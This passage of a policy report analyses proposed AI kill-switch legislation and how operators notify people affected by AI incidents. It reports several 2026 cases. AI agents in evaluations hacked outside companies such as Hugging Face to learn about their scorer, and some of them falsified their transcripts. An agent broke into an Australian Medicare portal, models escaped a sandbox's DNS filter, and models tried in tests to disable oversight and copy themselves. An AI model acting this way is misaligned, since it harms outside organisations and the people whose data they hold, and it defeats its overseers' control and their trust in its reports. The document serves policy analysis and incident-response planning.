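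Verification matters because a company can honestly but wrongly believe it has stopped everything, as OpenAI did before it found one more copy of its research model running. Such a mistake would probably go unpunished under the bill, because a technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in effect meanwhile. If the company received the order at noon on a Monday and used the full 48 hours, it might not get an answer until noon the following Monday, and no reply by the deadline would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for orders.

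Penalties reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The department would set the amount based on factors including how serious the violation was, any earlier violations, and whether the company disclosed it voluntarily. At the higher rate, a company that just meets the revenue threshold would lose a year's revenue from the technology in 25 days. A company that earns $50 billion a year might be able to afford to defy an order, since $20 million is about 15% of its daily revenue.

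### Would the July 2026 incident have counted?

Lieu's office claimed that the bill addresses the problems behind the attack on Hugging Face. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI identified its models, so the drafters could not have tested their definitions against the public facts of the case.

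The agents' conduct matches the bill's idea of loss of control fairly well. They attacked a company outside their task in order to learn about the scorer, a goal OpenAI did not intend. But the attack may not count as a covered incident, because those must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and it began in a test of hacking ability.

TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* concludes that the attack "may not itself qualify" for a shutdown order. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* says the law would not cover the attack at all, because it was "contained within a deliberate evaluation". That description seems inaccurate, since the agents ran commands on 41 of another company's production servers.

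The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment that simulates real conditions and uses adversarial methods to find an AI system's flaws. The agents left their controlled environment when they reached the internet on 8 July, so their actions at Hugging Face three days later were not red-teaming under this definition.

But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. A controlled environment is part of what distinguishes red-teaming from structured testing in general, so OpenAI could argue that structured testing doesn't need one. ExploitGym had set tasks and a scorer, and the evaluation was still running when the agents attacked. The government could answer that a test's structure includes its limits, so an agent that attacks an outside company is no longer taking part in the test. That reading is more sensible, because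 otherwise the exclusion would protect tests whose agents escape. But the wording could still lead to a long argument, which is a serious fault in an emergency power.

CISA could not settle the matter by rule. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* reports that the agency would determine which security incidents the bill covers, but the bill's text would let it update only the definitions of covered companies and covered technology. Congress would have to add a sentence to the bill, for example that the exclusion ends when a system leaves its controlled environment.

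Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, whereas OpenAI had not released the research model that did most of the hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, which helped, was available to customers. If the revenue test applies to each model separately, even a released model could be exempt at first. A model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so its developer would have no duties for it until at least 2028. The test makes sense only if it counts a company's revenue from all such models together, which CISA could clarify by rule.

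The testing exclusion would be much less of a problem for the 20 September incident, in which an agent got through a DNS filter, because that happened during a training run. The model was presumably still unreleased, so the second obstacle would remain.

Other rules treat the July attack differently. Under the EU Code, it would probably be a serious cybersecurity breach, reportable within five days. In California, it would not qualify as a loss of control incident, which requires death or injury. The state's deception category might apply, because some agents falsified their transcripts and ExploitGym was designed to provoke hacking, not deception. But the state would also have to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act's reporting duty would fit best, because it has no general exclusion for tests.

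The sponsors' other example, the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, is an even worse match for the bill. The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around one model's safeguards. A bypass found by people is not sabotage or concealment by the model, and nobody reported deaths or damage on the scale the bill covers, so the Secretary would probably have had no covered incident on which to base an order.

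### For and against a government shutdown power

Supporters argue that the ability to stop a dangerous system should not depend on a company's goodwill. Lieu argues that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, such as making financial transactions. In the same press release, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI points out that no law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute cites controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Connor Leahy of ControlAI calls the bill a step in the right direction but wants more work on the risk of human extinction.

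A company left to itself will tend to shut down an AI system too late, because much of the harm falls on other people. This is a better argument for a public shutdown power than the commercial one from Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who says "Brakes are the reason cars go fast". He expects developers with good controls to release products sooner and win customers. If he is right, companies already have a reason to build kill switches without a law.

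In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, makes the opposing case, doubting that the government could act quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. The July attack supports his doubt. Hugging Face cut the agents off two days after the breach began, a week before anyone at OpenAI connected the agents with the breach, and a company could take 15 days to report. A government order could still have been useful later, since OpenAI needed another ten days to find and stop every copy.

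Thierer also argues that a mandatory switch over an information technology is "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused", and he raises free-speech concerns under the First Amendment. Backers of a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" abandoned it partly over similar worries, according to Reason. The objection has some force against the bill as written, because an order has no end date and stays in effect during an appeal.

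His third concern is a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to exceed it. That could happen, but a company that has never tried to halt its model would at least have to reach the minimum. He adds that American law doesn't bind Chinese developers, so the burden would fall on their American competitors. Most of that burden would depend on how often the government issued orders, which nobody can estimate yet. He is less convincing when he describes the attack as a system that "was directed to do something, and then did it", because agents recognised in their own reasoning that the attack lay outside their task.

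DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) raises two doubts: the shutdown power would still rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies, and models might one day learn to bypass a switch. The bill's audits and penalties are meant to address the first doubt, but it addresses the second only by treating sabotage of a shutdown as an incident.

The FRONTIER Act addresses some of the objections about abuse. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to justify it at a hearing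 if the developer asked for one.

The two bills also set different triggers. The FRONTIER Act would allow an order before any harm occurs, but only against a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow an order only after a covered incident, though the incident need not have hurt anyone. An agent that hides its actions from a monitor might therefore trigger only the AI Kill Switch Act, while a model that could soon help someone build a biological weapon, but has not been involved in a covered incident, might trigger only the FRONTIER Act.

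### Progress by December 2026

Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January, and told Bloomberg Government that "it can be done in a lame duck session". If the bill does not pass by then, it lapses and he would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. House Democrats elected him caucus chair on 18 November, which gives him a say in the new Congress's agenda.

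The bill's chances should improve in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Moran, the Republican sponsor, will co-chair a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation. They also mention a roadmap from the business group Leadership Now Project that calls for mandatory incident reports and government authority to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

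The FRONTIER Act was changing at the same time. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties on incident reporting, third-party audits and transparency about catastrophic risk, and its summary lists SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the state laws it targets. Lau and colleagues relay a report that Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws and to require more incident reports, and that she might proceed without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Moran has a separate AI Incident Reporting Act (2026), which would give developers seven days to report an event once they know or reasonably believe it has occurred.

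The Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (4 December 2026) listed a kill switch among the ideas before Congress but found no clear consensus on which could become law. President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the AI industry and encourages it to police itself. He could veto a bill, and the Democrats' new majorities fall well short of the two thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto.

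## How customers and other affected parties are told

Incident laws mostly send reports to an authority, which can investigate but usually can't tell Ms Lee that the retailer's agent showed her record to a stranger. The retailer has to tell her, because only the retailer knows.

Some of the people harmed may have no dealings with the operator at all. They have no account, no contract and no reason to suspect that someone else's agent has been in their systems. The wider public also has an interest, because people are deciding whether to use the service and other operators may run the same software. Each audience needs different details:

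| | Affected customer | Third party whose systems the agent entered | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Which of her details the agent showed, and to whom in general terms | What the agent did, with commands and network addresses | The general course of events |
| Period | The time of the session | Exact times and the time zone, for searching logs | First and last day |
| Whether they were affected | A clear yes, no or possibly | Which accounts and machines | How many people, and how to check |
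| What the operator stopped | The feature she used | The agent, its credentials and any access it left behind | The service or model |
| What to do | Watch for fraud, ignore bad advice | Close the hole, replace credentials | Usually nothing |
| What is still unknown | Whether anyone kept a copy | What the operator's logs don't cover | The cause, if nobody has found it |
| When | Within about a day | As soon as the operator has good reason to think its agent was there | After the direct notices, or at once if the operator can't identify everyone affected |

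### Status pages, direct notices and corrections

A status page is the fastest channel and suits an outage, since everyone has the same problem. Customers can't learn from it whether their own records were exposed, and vague wording can hide a serious fault, as it did in Microsoft's first alert about Copilot and confidential e-mails. A direct notice can be specific, but it only helps if it reaches someone who will read it. A public post-mortem provides the fullest explanation but is published last. OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack 36 days after its first public notice. Outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated the key findings before publication.

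In the meantime, an operator can keep one page up to date with dated additions. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a page about the attack and described its findings as preliminary. It added updates on 28 and 29 July above the original text, so readers can compare the versions. In the first update, OpenAI clarified that what the original called "an even more capable pre-release model" was a research prototype never intended for release. It also disclosed that the models had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services, and that it was notifying the services' owners directly.

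The page works less well as a notice to people who may be affected. OpenAI gave no dates for the attack and did not say whether its own customers' data were involved. Its main advice to defenders was to apply for access to its models. It also wrote that "all evidence suggests" the models were fixated on finding a solution to the test, but METR concluded five weeks later that they had been looking more for information about the scorer. OpenAI did use the word "preliminary", which allowed for revision, but "all evidence" was too strong.

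Hugging Face also revised its account, clarifying that the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, of which about two and a half were inside its own systems. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that such changes don't discredit public reporting, but that making them silently would be a failure. The length of an incident determines which logs people search, so anyone who relied on the earlier wording needs to know that it changed.

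Dubach sorts claims into confirmed, assessed, unknown and corrected. The retailer might have confirmed that its agent showed Ms Lee's record in one other session but not know whether the viewer copied it. Reassurances need the same care. A company that has checked only some of its logs can honestly say "We found no bulk download in the logs we examined", but not the much stronger "no data left our systems".

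### What suppliers promise

The retailer may learn of a breach only if its model provider reports it. Under the EU's data protection law, a supplier that processes personal data for a customer must tell that customer about a breach "without undue delay". Suppliers' data-processing contracts often repeat this phrase without setting a deadline in hours. If the supplier takes 48 hours to tell the retailer and the retailer takes another 24 to tell Ms Lee, she hears after three days.

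Such a clause covers personal data, so it helps with G1 but does little for the other guarantees. If the provider's safety filter failed for a week, the retailer might have no contractual right to know. A better clause would require the provider to phone the retailer's on-duty number within 24 hours, and would cover the failure of any monitor the retailer relies on. A small customer may not be able to negotiate these terms.

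The companies' public commitments are more specific in places. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, give the time limits for the simpler cases, and Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* adds that complex ones have no fixed timetable. OpenAI and Anthropic executives described their practice towards affected parties and governments separately, in October:

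| Company and case | Who hears | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, case ready for disclosure | Public | 6 business days |
| OpenAI, minor investigation needed | Public | 12 business days |
| OpenAI, larger investigation needed | Public | None |
| OpenAI, incident affecting another organisation | That organisation | "Immediately", once OpenAI is confident; no number of days |
| Anthropic, unauthorised activity by its models | Australian authorities | "Within a matter of days, or sooner" |

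The slow track is generally for complex incidents that involve third parties, so the cases that matter most to outsiders have the loosest limit. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have been on this track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). OpenAI may issue an initial notice before an investigation ends, but the framework sets no deadline for one. The framework is voluntary, though an employee overruled about a disclosure can take the matter to senior leadership.

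It is still an improvement on OpenAI's earlier practice. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company as admitting that its disclosures had been "ad hoc" and that it had often waited to collect several cases. One of the six incidents it released with the framework dated from October 2025, eleven months earlier. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI had acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after outsiders reported them. The six reports describe single cases and, as OpenAI cautioned, can't show how often its models misbehave.

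### The Medicare portal

An experimental OpenAI agent had the task of researching spending on medicines in Australia. When it couldn't get the figures it wanted, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public files. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, didn't notice. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs most of what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

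| Date in 2026, eastern Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. (still 18 June in California) | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI e-mails an inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia's staff see the e-mail |
| 15 September, 6 p.m. | After confirming the weakness, the agency takes the portal offline |
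| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public |

OpenAI e-mailed the agency four weeks after documenting the breach. It later set a limit of twelve business days for publishing a case that needs a minor investigation, which in this case would have run out on 28 August. The e-mail went unread for a day and a half, and the portal stayed online for another four days. The agency caused part of that delay, but a telephone call to its security team would probably have prevented most of it.

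The notice was inaccurate despite the long wait. OpenAI wrote in the e-mail that it had found "no evidence" of access to credentials. On 28 September the company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), that statement lists credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Officials had already copied the earlier assurance into a briefing for the minister, which rated the incident as low impact. Someone who relied on the assurance would have had no reason to change the passwords.

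The government's first public account had a similar problem. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister describes the agents' contact with three other government sites as "entirely normal" and limited to public information. But four days later, OpenAI disclosed in a statement that agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health department's reporting system, and that it was unclear how much of the information should have been accessible.

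Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the response "was not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reports his explanation that the company had wanted more facts before it spoke to those affected. He had concluded that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the e-mail. The best reason to notify quickly is that the agency couldn't fix a vulnerability it didn't know about.

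### Three organisations that hadn't noticed

Anthropic acted much faster once it knew. It began reviewing its cybersecurity evaluations on Thursday 23 July, stopped them the same day, and by Friday had identified three incidents in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. On Monday it sent notices to all three organisations, but it had still not reached one of them when it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The two it reached had not detected the intrusions.

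Even so, the notices came about three months after the earliest intrusion, which happened in April. In the most serious case, the model had reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Only the organisation that owned the database could tell the people whose data was in those rows, and it couldn't do so until Anthropic notified it.

In another of the incidents, a model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Anthropic notified the registry that had hosted the package and a security company whose scanner was one of the 15 systems. Public notice is sometimes the only kind that works, because an operator may be unable to identify everyone who installed such a package. Publishing the package's name and the exact hour of the incident would let people check their own systems.

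Anthropic withheld most of the transcripts to protect the organisations affected, but promised to release one with light redactions. It also gave the wrong name for OpenAI's evaluation, and marked the correction on the page with the date, 3 August. The post is partly a defence of the company, and lists ways Anthropic's incidents differed from OpenAI's. Victims don't need that comparison, and a notice would be better without it.

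### What Cruise left out

Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company, quickly told regulators about a collision but was slow to tell them that its car had dragged a pedestrian. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit the pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over.

Cruise's staff met officials the next day and played them a video, but did not point out the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had meant to rely on the video to show officials what happened, even though a poor internet connection kept some of them from seeing all of it. Cruise also left the dragging out of a written report to the federal road safety agency.

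On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, citing both the danger to the public and Cruise's misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide two days later. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the road safety agency $1.5 million, and then a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

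A notice can mislead even when every statement in it is true. If the retailer wrote that its agent had shown "some account information" to another customer, that would be accurate, but Ms Lee would not learn that a stranger knows where she lives.

### How much to know before telling anyone

Kwon's original reason for waiting has some merit. A premature notice can name the wrong cause or the wrong people, and some readers will never see the correction. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, says in The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* that some governments ask for a deep analysis first, while others want to know "as soon as we know".

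An operator can satisfy both by sending two messages. It can send the first once it has evidence that an incident probably happened, and explain the incident in the second. Lehane's condition that OpenAI be "confident" allows this if it means confident that something happened, but requiring confidence about the extent would bring back the delay that Kwon apologised for. OpenAI showed that early notice is possible when it told Hugging Face about its agents on the day it made the connection.

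Unrepaired weaknesses are a better argument for delay, because attackers can use a published flaw until someone fixes it. This justifies keeping technical details from the public, but not from the system's owner, who has to make the repair. OpenAI did this in July by first describing the flawed product only as third-party software and naming it a week later.

Lawyers may fear, with reason, that a notice will become evidence against the company. When OpenAI apologised for the Medicare breach, the Australian government was still considering whether the breach had broken any laws. An operator can limit the risk by stating what happened without discussing fault. Cruise's fines suggest that leaving facts out can hurt a company more than disclosing them, at least when the audience is a regulator. The retailer could let its lawyers review a notice but send it if they haven't replied within, for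 example, two hours.

False alarms are a harder objection to warning customers to dismiss. Suppose a monitor's alert means a 30% chance that strangers have seen the records of 10,000 customers. A needless warning costs $3 per customer in calls and lost trust, and a justified one saves $20 per customer by helping people avoid fraud. The retailer should warn them, because the rule for deciding when to stop an agent puts the threshold here at a probability of 3/23, or 13%. But customers stop reading warnings after several false ones. If that reduces the saving to $5, the threshold rises to 3/8, or 37.5%, and the same alert no longer justifies a mass e-mail. A security team at another company would still rather be told, because it can check its logs in an hour.

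OpenAI lets organisations affected by its past incidents decide whether to be named, and otherwise publishes a general account. Services Australia's security chief planned to go further and ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent. An affected organisation has a good claim to control the use of its name, but a veto over all publication would also keep the information from other organisations with the same weakness.

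### A notice plan for G1

Suppose an alert arrives at 09:00 on a Monday because the agent has shown one customer another's record. At 09:12 a responder turns off the agent's access to accounts. By noon, staff have traced the fault to a software change on Saturday at 22:00 and found 140 customers whose records appeared in other people's sessions. They can tell from the log that the agent fetched another 2,300 records, but not for whom.

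| When | Who hears, and how | What the retailer tells them |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:45 | Everyone, on the status page | Account access is off because of a privacy fault; staff can help by telephone; next update at 13:00 |
| Monday 11:00 | The model provider and the supplier of the changed software, by telephone | The times and symptoms; a request to keep logs and check other customers |
| Monday 17:00 | The 140 customers, by e-mail, with calls to anyone known to be at risk | Which details another person saw, and when |
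| Tuesday 12:00 | The owners of the 2,300 unclear records, by e-mail | They may be affected; why the retailer can't yet tell; when it will write again |
| Tuesday 12:00 | The customers who saw the records, by e-mail | A request to delete any copies |
| Before Thursday 09:00 | The data protection authority | The report the law requires, marked as incomplete |
| The following Monday | Everyone who has had a direct notice | An update, even if there is nothing new |
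| Within 30 days | The public | A post-mortem with the cause and repairs |

Ms Lee's e-mail could be short:

> On Sunday at 15:40 our customer-service agent showed your name, home address and last three orders to another customer. It did not show your password or card number. We turned off the agent's access to accounts on Monday at 09:12. We don't know whether the other customer kept a copy. Please be suspicious of anyone who contacts you about these orders. We will write again by next Monday. If you need us sooner, or if someone knowing your address puts you in danger, call the number on your receipt.

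The e-mail mentions the address plainly because Ms Lee might be hiding from a violent former partner. It contains no link because fraudsters often imitate such messages. It doesn't identify the other customer, whose privacy the retailer must also protect.

If staff find 11 more affected customers on Wednesday, they write to those people that day and add a dated line to the public page updating the total from 140 to 151. The retailer should test its contacts when it rehearses the kill switch, because a supplier's emergency number that nobody has tried may lead to an inbox like the one in Canberra.

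### When a check was missing and nobody is known to be hurt

A breach of G4 needs a different plan. Suppose the safety classifier is off for six hours and 250,000 sessions go unchecked. At the rate G3 allows, two or three of them would contain dangerous advice, but the retailer doesn't know which. An immediate e-mail to 250,000 people about a program they have never heard of would worry them without giving them anything they could do about it.

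The retailer should first run the classifier on the stored sessions. The classifier will raise roughly 250 false flags, which take staff about 13 hours to read, so several people should share the work. If they find a customer who received bad advice about mixing cleaning products, they should phone her at once, without waiting for the other results. If the retailer hasn't kept the sessions, it can't search for such customers, and the best substitute is a public warning to anyone who asked about household chemicals during those six hours.

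If the search finds nothing, only business partners whose contracts depend on the check need direct notice. Whether to tell the public is harder to decide, and companies can easily choose not to. OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring of 2026 but didn't disclose it, on the grounds that it wasn't a security incident. After Reuters reported the episode, OpenAI promised criteria for such cases. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the EU code OpenAI had signed sets deadlines, but none for this kind of event.

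The retailer promised that the classifier would run on every session, but for six hours it didn't. It would be enough for the retailer to post a dated entry on its website within a week or so, giving the hours and number of sessions affected, the result of the later search, and the share of violations that such a search usually misses.
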